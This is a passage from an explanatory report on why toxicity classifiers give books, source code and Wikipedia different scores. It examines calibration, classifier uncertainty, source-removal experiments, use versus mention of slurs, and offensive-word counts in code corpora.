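Calibration can fail even within the training domain. Surana's standard classifier had an expected calibration error of just 0.013 on news comments, meaning that its scores differed from the observed frequencies by about one percentage point on average. But the error was 0.039 on comments that mentioned women and 0.144 on those that mentioned Jews. Only 83 comments mentioned Jews, so random variation probably inflates that figure, but the 566 comments that mentioned women still had about four times the error of comments that mentioned no group. Both groups were too small a share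 of the test data to affect the overall figure much. A classifier's published calibration error could hide poor calibration on technical text in the same way.

### Hesitant scores and confident errors

A score of 0.2 can arise in two ways, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which one applies. The classifier may have been trained on thousands of similar comments, a fifth of which were toxic, which makes 0.2 a well-founded estimate. Or the text may resemble nothing in the classifier's training data, and 0.2 is just what the calculation happens to produce. The second is a *hesitant score*, a middling number based on little evidence.

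Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the labels, because people disagree about whether, for example, a sarcastic remark is toxic, and more training comments won't settle it. Model uncertainty, which is the kind the Gopher conjecture is about, comes from gaps in the training data, such as words the classifier has never processed, and more data can reduce it.

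A *confident error* is a score near 0 or 1 that human readers would reject. Surana gives several examples from comments labelled harmless. "His skin is white like the Clintons" scored 0.91, and a comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" scored 0.88. These scores come from strong but misleading evidence rather than a lack of evidence.

Discarding a classifier's low-confidence predictions removes many errors, but high-confidence errors remain. When Surana dropped the 30% of predictions closest to 0.5, the classifier's overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Before this filtering, the error rate for comments that mentioned white people was about 20 percentage points higher than for comments that mentioned no group. Afterwards, it was still 11 points higher.

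Uncertainty in the classifier would explain the pattern in code, where many files seem to have slightly raised scores but very few reach 0.5, but not the pattern in BookCorpus2, where 18% of samples reached that score. The view would cover those books only if Perspective made many fairly confident errors on fiction, which is a stronger claim than the one in the Gopher paper.

Research on other classifiers doesn't settle whether unfamiliar text mostly causes low-confidence predictions or confident errors. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that a classifier based on BERT made over-confident wrong predictions on texts that belonged to none of its categories. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found that BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, were much better calibrated on new kinds of text than older models, which were over-confident.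 But the second paper used new datasets for the same tasks, such as detecting paraphrases, so every text still belonged to one of the categories. Neither paper's tests involved toxicity, and Perspective's English model as of 2020 was a convolutional network, not a model of BERT's type.

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues at IBM (2025) ran a more direct test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They trained a version of the language model Llama 2 to recognise toxic news comments, then gave it short Python programming problems and school mathematics problems to check whether its confidence could be used to tell that these were not comments. Confidence here means how far the prediction is from an even split between toxic and harmless.

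In random pairs of one comment and one Python problem, the classifier was less confident about the Python problem 78% of the time. But it was never as unconfident about a Python problem as it was about the 5% of comments with the lowest confidence. If the Python problems scored on the harmless side, as one would expect, slightly raised scores on many ordinary files would produce this pattern.

The mathematics problems had the opposite effect. The classifier was more confident about a comment than about a mathematics problem only 41% of the time, so it was usually more confident about mathematics. So unfamiliar text doesn't always make a classifier less confident. The researchers had trained it only on comments with a toxicity label of 0 or above 0.6, and leaving out disputed comments may have made it more confident in general.

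### Measuring uncertainty separately from the score

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to train several copies of a classifier from different random starting points and compare their scores. If ten copies all give a text 0.2, they consistently rate it as mildly suspicious. If eight give it 0.02 and two give it 0.92, the average is also 0.2, but the scores vary widely, which indicates uncertainty. Kivlichan and colleagues tried this with ten BERT models. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which runs a single model ten times with random parts switched off, and a method that makes a model less certain the more a text differs from its training data.

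None of these methods made the classifier much better at ranking comments from news sites, and every version trained in the standard way had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.79. Uncertainty was more useful for finding mistakes. Kivlichan and colleagues simulated a system in which human moderators check a limited number of comments. When moderators received the most uncertain comments instead of the highest-scoring ones, the share of checked comments that the classifier had got wrong rose by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers measured uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average score. This measure is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it picks out middling scores but doesn't show whether the cause is disagreement among people or a gap in the training data. Distinguishing these causes requires the spread between the copies' scores.

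Agreement between copies of the classifier rules out one kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out a confident error. Copies trained on the same comments can all learn the same misleading pattern, so they may agree on a high score for "kill" in a harmless program.

Another approach is to measure how far a text is from the training data, regardless of its score. Abbas and colleagues used a language model to write examples of text other than comments, then trained a classifier on them with a third category for out-of-domain text. It separated the Python and the mathematics problems from comments perfectly and remained about as accurate on the comments themselves. It was less reliable on text that differed less from comments. At the setting that accepted 95% of comments, it also accepted 10% of sentences from a film-review dataset.

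The result shows that a classifier can detect that code is unfamiliar even when its confidence in the toxicity prediction reveals very little. But it can still score unfamiliar text correctly, as when it gives a harmless program a score of 0.02.

Measuring the classifier's error requires human labels, and Wu and Resnick advise against ever estimating the share of toxic texts in a new dataset without them. To collect the labels, they divide the texts into bands by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and have people judge a sample from each band. This gives enough high-scoring texts to judge even when they are rare, and the share judged toxic in each band gives the calibration curve for that source. The results then have to be weighted by the number of texts in each band, because high-scoring texts make up a larger share of the sample than of the source.

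Researchers also have to decide what to ask judges about code or novels, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity assumes a conversation. Judges asked whether a file would make someone leave a discussion may answer differently from judges asked whether it contains anything offensive.

### What the view predicts

If the classifier is misreading code or books, human readers would be expected to judge many of the high-scoring texts harmless, and a larger share than among high-scoring comments. Sarker and colleagues found such a difference in messages about code, where Perspective's precision was 0.40, compared with 0.76 on ordinary comments. But precision also falls when toxic text is rarer, so a better test is whether the classifier flags a larger fraction of harmless code or books than of harmless comments. For intermediate scores, the equivalent test is whether harmless programs score higher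 than harmless encyclopaedia articles of the same length.

If the Gopher version of the view is right and the classifier is uncertain about code, its scores for code should cluster in the low middle of the scale, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.4, with few above 0.5. Separately trained copies of the classifier should also disagree more about code than about comments. A source with many scores near 0.9 would not fit this explanation. Those scores could still be wrong, but only with human labels could we tell such confident errors from real toxicity.

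Finally, if the classifier is misreading unfamiliar text, training it on labelled examples of that text should lower the scores of harmless texts while leaving those of toxic texts high. If harmless code still scored high after such training, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation. Sarker and colleagues retrained one classifier on code-review comments, and its F-score, which combines precision with the share of toxic texts caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.88. But most of that gain came from catching toxic comments it had missed before. The old version had scored many toxic comments too low, whereas misreading would explain GitHub's high scores only if the classifier scored harmless text too high.

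## The view that the sources differ in what they contain

The other explanation is that the scores are broadly right, and books score higher than encyclopaedia articles because they contain more insults, sex and violence. If so, human readers would rank the sources in much the same order as Perspective does.

### What each source contains

Wikipedia's policies require a neutral point of view and a formal tone. An article may describe a massacre or a pornographic film, but its editors aren't supposed to insult anyone or write to arouse. Novelists have no such rules, and their characters swear, threaten each other and have sex. Many readers would call passages like these rude or explicit if they read them out of context.

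Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, searched BookCorpus for words on a widely used list of obscenities and slurs, rather than using a toxicity classifier. BookCorpus is a collection of free self-published books from the ebook site Smashwords that Google used to train BERT. Of its 74 million sentences, 984,028 (1.3%) contained at least one listed word. A random sample of these sentences included mild swearing, pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs. Romance was the largest genre, at 26% of the books, and one romance novel opened with a warning that it was for adults only.

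That rate is high enough to matter for long samples. Sentences in BookCorpus average 13 words, so a 2,000-token sample of perhaps 1,500 words has about 115 sentences, and an average of 1.5 of them would contain a listed word. BookCorpus2, the newer collection, comes from the same website. In NVIDIA's tests, 18% of its samples scored 0.5 or higher, and real profanity and sex could plausibly account for a figure of that size. But Bandy and Vincent caution that a listed word doesn't make a sentence offensive, and they didn't do the same count for Wikipedia.

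The differences between book collections also support this view. In NVIDIA's corpus, the pre-1919 books from Project Gutenberg had a much smaller share of high-scoring samples than the modern self-published books in BookCorpus2. If Perspective gave books high scores because they are unlike online comments, the Gutenberg books should have scored highest, since their language is the least like that of modern comments. Source code is even less like a comment than a novel is, yet under 1% of its samples reached 0.5. Being unlike a comment therefore doesn't predict on its own which sources get high scores. The amount of sex and swearing in modern popular fiction might explain the difference between the book collections.

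*The Pile* (2021), the paper on the dataset of that name, explains that the dataset's creators had already downloaded and processed Literotica, a website for erotic stories, but left it out partly because it contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes. They also left out the record of debates in the US Congress since 1800 because they found a large quantity of "extremely racist content" in it. Congressional speeches are mostly formal, so a source can have a polite tone and still contain harmful content.

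The Pile's compilers took every text-based file under 100 kilobytes from the GitHub repositories they selected, so the code data would include documentation, programmers' comments and short word lists as well as programs. The list of offensive words that Bandy and Vincent used is on GitHub, where programmers can copy it into software that blocks such words. The size limit would exclude most large datasets of toxic comments, and the Pile stores its main collection of programmers' chat logs as a separate source. Offensive files may therefore explain some of the highest scores in code, but they are too rare to explain why code's average is higher than Wikipedia's.

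Longpre and colleagues attribute the high scores of books to their content. They write that books have well-edited sentences but also "strong language and erotic subjects", which they say explains why a text-quality classifier rated high-toxicity documents above low-toxicity ones. However, that classifier gives higher ratings to text that resembles Wikipedia and books, so books were almost certain to do well. High-toxicity documents also had above-average quality ratings in C4, which consists of web pages (1.2 times the average, compared with 1.1 times in the Pile). Longpre and colleagues may well be right about what books contain, but their evidence is mainly Perspective's scores, whose reliability is in dispute.

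### Training models without one of the sources

Longpre and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on the whole Pile. They then trained nine more models of the same size, each time leaving out a different one of the Pile's nine groups of sources. If books really contain more toxic language than other sources, a model trained without them should produce less of it.

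The researchers measured toxic generation by having the models continue two kinds of text:

- **Openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*.** Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, and Perspective scored them. The result is the percentage of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher, with separate figures for toxic and harmless openings.
- **Templates that mention a gender, race or religion.** Each model wrote 50 continuations per template. The result is the average percentage of continuations that scored 0.5 or higher.

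They also measured how well the models could identify toxic text. They trained each model further on three labelled collections of offensive and harmless statements (Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and Toxigen), then tested how reliably it ranked offensive statements above harmless ones.

The combined scores in the table match the average percentage change relative to the model trained on the whole Pile. A negative score means less toxic text in the generation tests and worse detection of toxicity in the identification tests.

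| Removed | Share of data | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | Identity templates | Combined generation | Combined identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
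| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2 | −0.4 |

Removing academic, legal or biomedical text changed toxic generation by between −1.2 and +0.8.

At face value, the results fit well with the view that the sources differ in what they contain. Removing books reduced toxic generation more than removing any other source, and removing Wikipedia increased it the most. Removing code made almost no difference, although code and mathematics made up nearly a fifth of the data. Models seem to learn toxic language from books, a more neutral style from Wikipedia, and neither from code.

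But the effects of removing a source may be mostly noise. About two-thirds of the −6.2 for books comes from the identity templates, where toxic continuations fell from 46 to 40 per 1,000, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two figures overlap heavily. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They reported two sets of results for a baseline model trained on all of C4, with figures of 3.9 and 3.4 on the identity templates. That 13% difference is the same size as the effect of removing books. On the combined generation score, the two sets of results differ by about 4.5 points, more than the effect of removing Wikipedia.

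Perspective also scored the models' output. If it tends to wrongly rate the style of fiction as toxic, a model trained without novels would get a lower score just because its writing was less like fiction. This problem is probably smaller for the output than for the books, since a short continuation of a sentence from the web resembles a comment more closely than a book chapter does.

The identification results avoid this problem because their labels don't come from Perspective. They also look less noisy, as the two C4 baselines differ by only about 0.2 points on the combined score. Removing books, OpenWeb or Common Crawl made models worse at recognising toxic statements by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The models may have learned from fewer examples of toxic language, or they may have become worse at understanding text in general. The same three removals also most reduced the models' ability to answer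 ordinary questions, which fell by 2.7% without books.

Removing a source also increases how much a model trains on the others. Every model trained on the same total, about 185 billion tokens, so a model without code saw nearly a quarter more of everything else, including books. If code contained no toxic language, one might expect toxic generation to rise noticeably without it. It rose by 0.6 points, which is too small, given the noise, to show whether code is harmless or slightly toxic. Removing Wikipedia increased the share of every other source by only about 2%, which could hardly explain the 4.2-point rise in toxic generation. Either Wikipedia has an unusually strong influence on a model's style or the result is due to chance.

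Removing OpenWeb had almost as large an effect on toxic generation as removing books, even though OpenWeb's average toxicity score is about a third of that for books. A source's toxicity score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model. The test may partly explain this result, because the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* come from pages that Reddit users linked to, and the OpenWeb data was collected the same way. Removing OpenWeb therefore removed the training text most similar to the test.

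The models were also small. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many, and books could affect a model of that size quite differently.

### Whether depicting abuse is toxic

The disagreement between the two explanations is partly about what "toxic" means, so two people could agree about what every passage contains and still disagree about whether the classifier works. Suppose people read 100 high-scoring passages from novels and find that the author promotes hatred in 10, a character is abusive or has explicit sex in 60, and the other 30 contain nothing offensive. If depictions count as toxic, the classifier's precision is 70%, and novels really are more toxic than encyclopaedia articles. If only the author's own hostility counts, precision is 10%, and most of the high scores are errors.

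Philosophers of language make a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can tell the difference when the language is hateful. They collected hateful statements and expert-written replies that repeated some of the wording to reject it. One reply traced the claim that Jews are greedy to medieval stereotypes.

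Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose language model, wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. Because the samples were small, Perspective's true rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. An unfamiliar format doesn't explain these errors, since Perspective is built for short online messages like these replies. Gligorić and colleagues note that journalists, teachers and courts also have to quote harmful language.

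An encyclopaedia article about a slur is a clear case of mention, because it repeats the word many times to explain where it came from and whom people used it against. Supporters of either explanation would probably call a high score for the article an error, but a filter that looks only for listed words would still delete it.

A slur in a novel's dialogue is harder to classify. One character uses the word to hurt another, but the novelist is only reporting it, perhaps to condemn it. Under Jigsaw's definition, a remark is toxic if it would make someone leave a conversation, so the classification depends on whether that means the characters' conversation or the reader's experience of the book. The novelist's attitude may also become clear only several chapters later. Neither a classifier that gets 100 tokens at a time, as in the Gopher study, nor a human judge who read only the same extract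 could take that into account.

Bandy and Vincent give a reason to worry about such passages even if the author meant no harm. An adult who picks up an explicit novel knows what to expect, but a language model trained on it could produce similar text for someone who never asked for it. A developer with this concern would care more about the wording a model might repeat than about the author's intentions.

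A blocklist in a code repository consists almost entirely of offensive words, with no sentence to show that they are there to be blocked. Many readers would find the list offensive in a comment thread, but as part of a program it helps protect people from abuse. The file is therefore extremely toxic under a definition based on wording but harmless under one based on intent. A model trained on it would learn which words are offensive, but it wouldn't get any examples of people using them to insult each other.

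The Pile's compilers had a similar problem when they tried to count offensive words in each source. They wanted to sort a word list into slurs, sexual terms, words that were both and words that were neither. They gave up, partly because a word's category can depend on its context.

### Labelling pages as safe, topical or toxic

One solution is to give depiction its own label. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic, separately for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a history of riots or an article about why some people believe the Earth is flat. A toxic page promotes or takes part in the harm, for example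 by endorsing terrorism or explaining how to buy illegal drugs. This "toxic" category is therefore broader than Perspective's and can include politely written pages.

To get reliable labels, two experts independently classified 491 web pages and discussed the ones they disagreed about. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even with detailed guidelines, they sometimes disagreed about whether a page discussed something harmful or promoted it. The researchers then wrote instructions for the language model GPT-4o to apply the same labels and used it to label 3 million pages. They used about 250,000 of these to train HarmFormer, a classifier that is much smaller and cheaper to run. HarmFormer takes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and assigns one of the three labels for each kind of harm.

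Both classifiers did well overall but had trouble with hate and violence. In the table, recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Compared with | Precision, all harms | Recall, all harms | Precision, hate and violence | Recall, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions | experts' labels | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4o's labels | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

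HarmFormer was designed to distinguish depicting harm from endorsing it, but Mendu and colleagues found that most of its false positives were pages that report harm without justifying it, such as an account of someone's hateful remarks. GPT-4o made the same mistake, and HarmFormer probably learned it from GPT-4o's labels. HarmFormer's true precision on hate and violence is uncertain, because the comparison treats GPT-4o's labels as correct.

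The researchers also tested Perspective on the experts' 491 pages. They cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and counted a page as toxic if its highest-scoring piece reached 0.4. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.51. Recall was low partly because the definitions differed, as Perspective isn't meant to detect drug sales or misinformation. The precision may not hold for ordinary web pages, because the researchers deliberately chose a set with many toxic pages.

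Topical pages are common enough for this confusion to distort measurements of a corpus. These are the shares that GPT-4o found in a million pages from each of three web collections, including FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl:

| Collection | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
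| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

In C4, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about nine to one. If a classifier wrongly flagged a tenth of the pages that only discuss these subjects, it would flag almost as many harmless pages as there are toxic ones.

Mendu and colleagues tested their classifiers on web pages and on a set of short texts that OpenAI had labelled for moderation, but they give no separate figures for novels, encyclopaedia articles or code. An article about a slur would be easy to label, since it is plainly topical. Fiction would need new rules, because the published definitions treat artistic nudity as topical and graphic sexual exploitation as toxic but don't cover a racist character in a novel that isn't racist. A single label for a whole novel would also hide differences within it, since one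 book can contain hundreds of harmless pages, a few violent ones and a narrator whose opinions the author doesn't share.

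## Whether source code is toxic or only unfamiliar

Source code contains little conversational prose of the kind Jigsaw used to train Perspective. Most of it is the programming language's keywords (such as "if" and "return"), punctuation, and identifiers, which are the names programmers choose for functions and variables. The ordinary prose is in comments, which are notes the computer ignores, and in strings, which are text the program displays or processes. Some files hold only data. *Think Before You Code* (2026) lists identifiers, strings and comments among the places where harmful content can occur in code.

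### Technical words and real insults

Programmers often use words that would sound violent or degrading elsewhere. In *From Codebases to LLMs*, Tan, Rahman and Tan (2026) searched 461 code repositories from projects of the Linux Foundation, an umbrella organisation for open-source software. They looked for terms that an industry initiative wants programmers to replace, such as "master/slave" and "whitelist". Most of these terms aren't insults, so the search shows how common such vocabulary is but doesn't measure offensive language. "Abort" alone appeared 24,354 times, in 296 of the repositories.

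Programmers often have no choice about the word. C has a standard function called "abort", and JavaScript has a built-in component called AbortController. Only 9% of the matches were in comments, compared with 32% in identifiers and 29% in documentation. The Linux kernel had a function called "d_genocide" until its developers removed the name.

Here is an invented example in C:

```c
/* Parent is dead: kill its children, then abort. */
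for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    kill(child[i], SIGKILL);
abort();
```

A "child" is a program that another program started, and "kill" sends it a signal to stop. The code shuts down some leftover programs and then itself. Programmers would not find it offensive, but on a news site the first line would seem to describe mass killing.

The next example, in Python, contains a real insult:

```python
# Whoever wrote this date parser is an idiot.
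def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return int(year), int(month), int(day)
```

The simple classifier from earlier, which adds up evidence $z$ and converts it into a score, shows how these two files might differ. Suppose that a harmless text starts at $z=-3$, that each use of "dead", "kill" or "abort" adds 0.4, and that "idiot" adds 5. The C example has five of the violent words, so

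$$z = -3 + 5 \times 0.4 = -1, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27.$$

The Python example has $z=2$ and scores 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier labels both files correctly. But if a source has thousands of files like the C example and very few like the Python one, the harmless files will determine its average score. The weights are invented, and Perspective's calculation is much more complicated.

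A small change in a comment's wording can also change whom it insults, and so whether it is toxic. "I am an idiot, I forgot leap years" insults only the person who wrote it. "This parser is stupid" could be the same kind of self-criticism, or it could be rude to a colleague who wrote the parser. The file often doesn't show who wrote which line, so even a human reader might not be able to tell.

### Detectors tested on programmers' messages

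Most research on toxicity and software concerns the messages programmers send each other. In the largest early comparison, Sarker and colleagues labelled 6,533 code review comments, in which programmers discuss proposed changes to a program, and 4,140 messages from a developers' chat room. They then tested five classifiers on both sets and on 3,000 ordinary online comments from Jigsaw's data. The table gives each classifier's F-score.

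| Classifier | Ordinary comments | Developers' chat | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| STRUDEL (Perspective adapted for software) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| DPCNN (neural network trained on Jigsaw's data) | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| BERT trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| A hate speech detector trained on tweets | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Sarker and colleagues concluded that none of the five classifiers was good enough for practical use. All of them did worst on code review, the more formal of the two kinds of message. They handled swearing well but made mistakes on "execute", "garbage", "dummy", "naked" (as in a "naked pointer") and "dump". They could also label harmless sentences such as "Remove the old, dead code" as toxic. Deleting these words before scoring isn't safe, because programmers also use them as insults, for example when they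 call a colleague's work garbage.

These results are weaker evidence that classifiers misread technical text than they appear, because the test set contains far more high-scoring comments than code review normally does. The researchers ran Perspective on all 1.34 million code review comments they had collected, and only 3,213 (0.24%) scored above 0.5. They put all of these in the test set, along with an equal number from each lower band of scores.

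Perspective's precision on code review was 0.40, so about 1,900 of the 3,213 high-scoring comments were harmless, or roughly one in 700 of all the comments collected. Perspective wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ordinary comments, judging by its published precision and recall. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because code review probably includes many short replies that are easy to classify. Still, Perspective's precision on code review seems to be low mainly because toxic comments are rare there, not because it flags an unusually high share of harmless ones.

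The two neural networks trained on Jigsaw's data, by contrast, mostly scored unfamiliar text too low. They missed more than 70% of the toxic code review comments and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones, compared with 5% of harmless ordinary comments.

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) used 19,651 code review comments, of which 3,757 were toxic. Two people marked the exact words that made each of these comments toxic, and the researchers trained models to find those words. The best model had an F-score of 0.88. The labels were strict enough that "Yeah that sucked, fixed done" counted as toxic because of "sucked".

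Mishra and Chatterjee (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, tested the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,597 comments from GitHub issues, where people discuss bugs and requests. People had labelled 102 of them as toxic. With the best prompt, the model caught 96 of the 102 but also flagged 100 other comments, for a precision of 0.49. The researchers blamed 46 of the 106 errors on mistakes in the human labels. If all 46 were toxic comments that people had labelled as harmless, the model's precision would be about 0.72.

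### Newer results on GitHub discussions

Later studies cover far more projects. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) applied a detector designed for code review to comments from 2,828 GitHub projects and checked 600 of the comments by hand. Profanity was the most common kind of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults.

For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) labelled 124,757 discussions from 340 projects. A small language model made the first judgement, a second program picked out the 1,874 discussions where the model was most likely to be wrong, and two of the researchers reviewed those. After this review, 946 discussions (0.76%) were labelled toxic.

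The researchers also trained ToxiShield, a recent detector for software text, and tested it on 5,000 of the discussions. Its F-score for toxic discussions was only 0.148. This score and its overall accuracy of 84% imply that it wrongly flagged about one in seven harmless discussions and caught only about a third of the toxic ones. It often flagged a discussion because of a single frustrated phrase, regardless of the rest. ToxiShield's developers had already reported that it sometimes misinterprets technical jargon and code as hostile.

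Large general-purpose models can make the opposite error and miss toxic text. On an older set of 898 discussions, Rahman and colleagues found that Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, correctly classified all 696 harmless discussions but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Technical vocabulary evidently didn't cause it to flag harmless discussions. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) still lists "kill", "dead" and "dump" as words that can mislead generic detectors, so the effect of such words may depend a great deal on the type of classifier.

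These studies all tested programmers' messages about code, not code itself. Such messages are written in sentences and have recipients who could take offence, so they are much closer to news comments than programs are. The closest the studies came to testing code was scoring messages that had snippets pasted into them. Sarker and colleagues blamed such snippets for several errors and recommended removing them before scoring. This suggests that code can mislead a toxicity classifier, but it doesn't show how often or by how much.

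### An audit that included code files

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wanted to add short moral reflections to the harmful documents in a pretraining corpus. To find those documents, they ran SafeLM, a safety classifier that rates each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), on documents from Dolma 3, a large public corpus. SafeLM rated 1% of them as severe.

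The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger language model, re-rate a sample of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had rated severe, Claude rated only 2.7% severe and 61% benign (0 or 1), with the rest in between. Typical false positives included source code, chemical safety data sheets, search-engine spam and website ownership records.

SafeLM rated only 1% of the corpus as severe, so even if nearly all of those ratings were wrong, it would have wrongly given that rating to less than 1% of all documents. Its low precision therefore doesn't mean that it misjudges most documents. Minder and colleagues deliberately accepted many false positives because adding a reflection to a harmless document does little damage. The same errors would do more damage if a developer deleted every document the classifier flagged.

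The audit gives no figures for code. Even if the share of false positives that were source code were known, it would be hard to interpret without knowing how much code was in the sampled corpus. The second opinion came from Claude, a language model, and there were no human labels to check it against. Claude would have to be wrong about a very large number of documents for SafeLM's precision to be high, but its judgements of code could be less reliable than its others.

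SafeLM also differs from Perspective in being a safety classifier, so the two may make different errors. A rating of 5 for a harmless program corresponds to a toxicity score near 1, so it is a confident error. The audit therefore shows that a classifier can be badly wrong about code, but it doesn't explain why Perspective gives so much code slightly raised scores.

### Counting offensive words in code

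Counting offensive words is another way to find out what code contains. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora, including The Stack, a collection of 545 million code files, for words from a list of possibly offensive terms. They also ran a simple classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. The table compares The Stack with four of the other corpora. The last column combines the list's two offensive categories, terms for minorities and other offensive words.

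| Corpus | Contents | Documents flagged by classifier | Documents with a listed word | Listed words per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | web pages linked from Reddit | 16.5% | 13.8% | 477 |
| S2ORC | academic papers | 10.5% | 16.6% | 136 |
| The Pile | mixed | 8.3% | 7.7% | 312 |
| C4 | web pages, filtered by word list | 5.8% | 0.01% | 1 |
| The Stack | source code | 1.2% | 1.9% | 59 |

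By either method, only one or two code files in a hundred contain anything that might be offensive. Short files can't explain the low figure, because the average file in The Stack is almost three times as long as the average page in OpenWebText. The rate per token is less comparable, because code contains many symbols, which may count as tokens.

Some of the flagged files are probably harmless. *The Pile* reports that a closely related classifier treats the German article "die" as profane in any context, and "die" is also a command in Perl and PHP. But a search for whole words can miss an insult inside a longer identifier such as "fixIdiotBug". *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models* (2025) argues that methods designed for ordinary text are ineffective at finding harmful content in code.

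The listed words are concentrated in relatively few files. The Stack has about 89 million of them in about 10 million files, or nearly nine per affected file, while the Pile has between five and six per affected document. Lists of banned words would produce this pattern, as would identifiers that a program uses repeatedly, but a few enormous files could produce it too.

Some source code does contain real swearing. Strehmel's bachelor's thesis, *Is there a Correlation between the Use of Swearwords and Code Quality* (2023), compared over 3,800 repositories that contained swearwords with about 7,600 others, according to the extract in Boing Boing's *sweary source code comments a sign of competence* (2023). The ones with swearwords had better code on average. But Strehmel deliberately looked for repositories with swearing, so his numbers don't show how common it is. Developers of code models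 also filter for it. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes counting hateful, abusive and profane keywords in every file, including the comments, and removing files with too many.

The counts from The Stack make it possible to estimate how much of code's average toxicity score could come from offensive words. In the Pile, the group containing code had a mean score of about 0.15, compared with 0.09 for Wikipedia. Suppose that the 1.85% of code files with a listed word all had the maximum score of 1, and that every other file scored 0.09, like an average Wikipedia article. The mean for code would then be

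$$0.0185 \times 1 + 0.9815 \times 0.09 \approx 0.107.$$

That accounts for a little over a quarter of the difference between code and Wikipedia, even with the most generous assumption about the scores. To explain the whole difference, between 6% and 7% of code files would need a score of 1, or about 15% would need a score of 0.5. The estimate is rough because The Stack isn't the same collection as the Pile's code group, but offensive content could be the main explanation only if the actual share of offensive files were several times higher than Elazar and colleagues found.

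The evidence suggests that code scores higher than Wikipedia mainly because the classifiers misread it. Most of the difference seems to come from harmless files that score slightly too high, although real insults and word lists may account for many of the few files that score above 0.5. The results for the model trained without code are consistent with this, but that experiment was too noisy to be strong evidence.

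It is less clear what raises the scores of harmless files. It could be technical words that sound violent, the lack of friendly conversational phrases, the unusual punctuation or the short extracts. The studies of programmers' messages support only the first explanation.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would add human judgements to the comparison suggested earlier, between GitHub files and Wikipedia articles cut to the same length. Programmers would judge a sample from each band of scores, without knowing the scores. They would record whether each text insults someone, contains an offensive word without insulting anyone, or does neither.

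If source code files with no offensive content still scored higher than the equivalent articles, the classifier would be overestimating the toxicity of code. If the difference disappeared once the offensive files were removed, their content would explain it. Both could be partly true, and the sizes of the two effects would show which mattered more.

A cheaper experiment could identify the cause without any human labels. Researchers would make altered copies of each file and score them again:

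- **Neutral words.** Replacing "kill" with "stop" and "dead" with "ended" everywhere would show how much the technical vocabulary contributes.
- **No comments.** Removing the comments would show whether the score comes from the prose or from the program. Removing the same number of bytes of code from another copy would control for the change in length.
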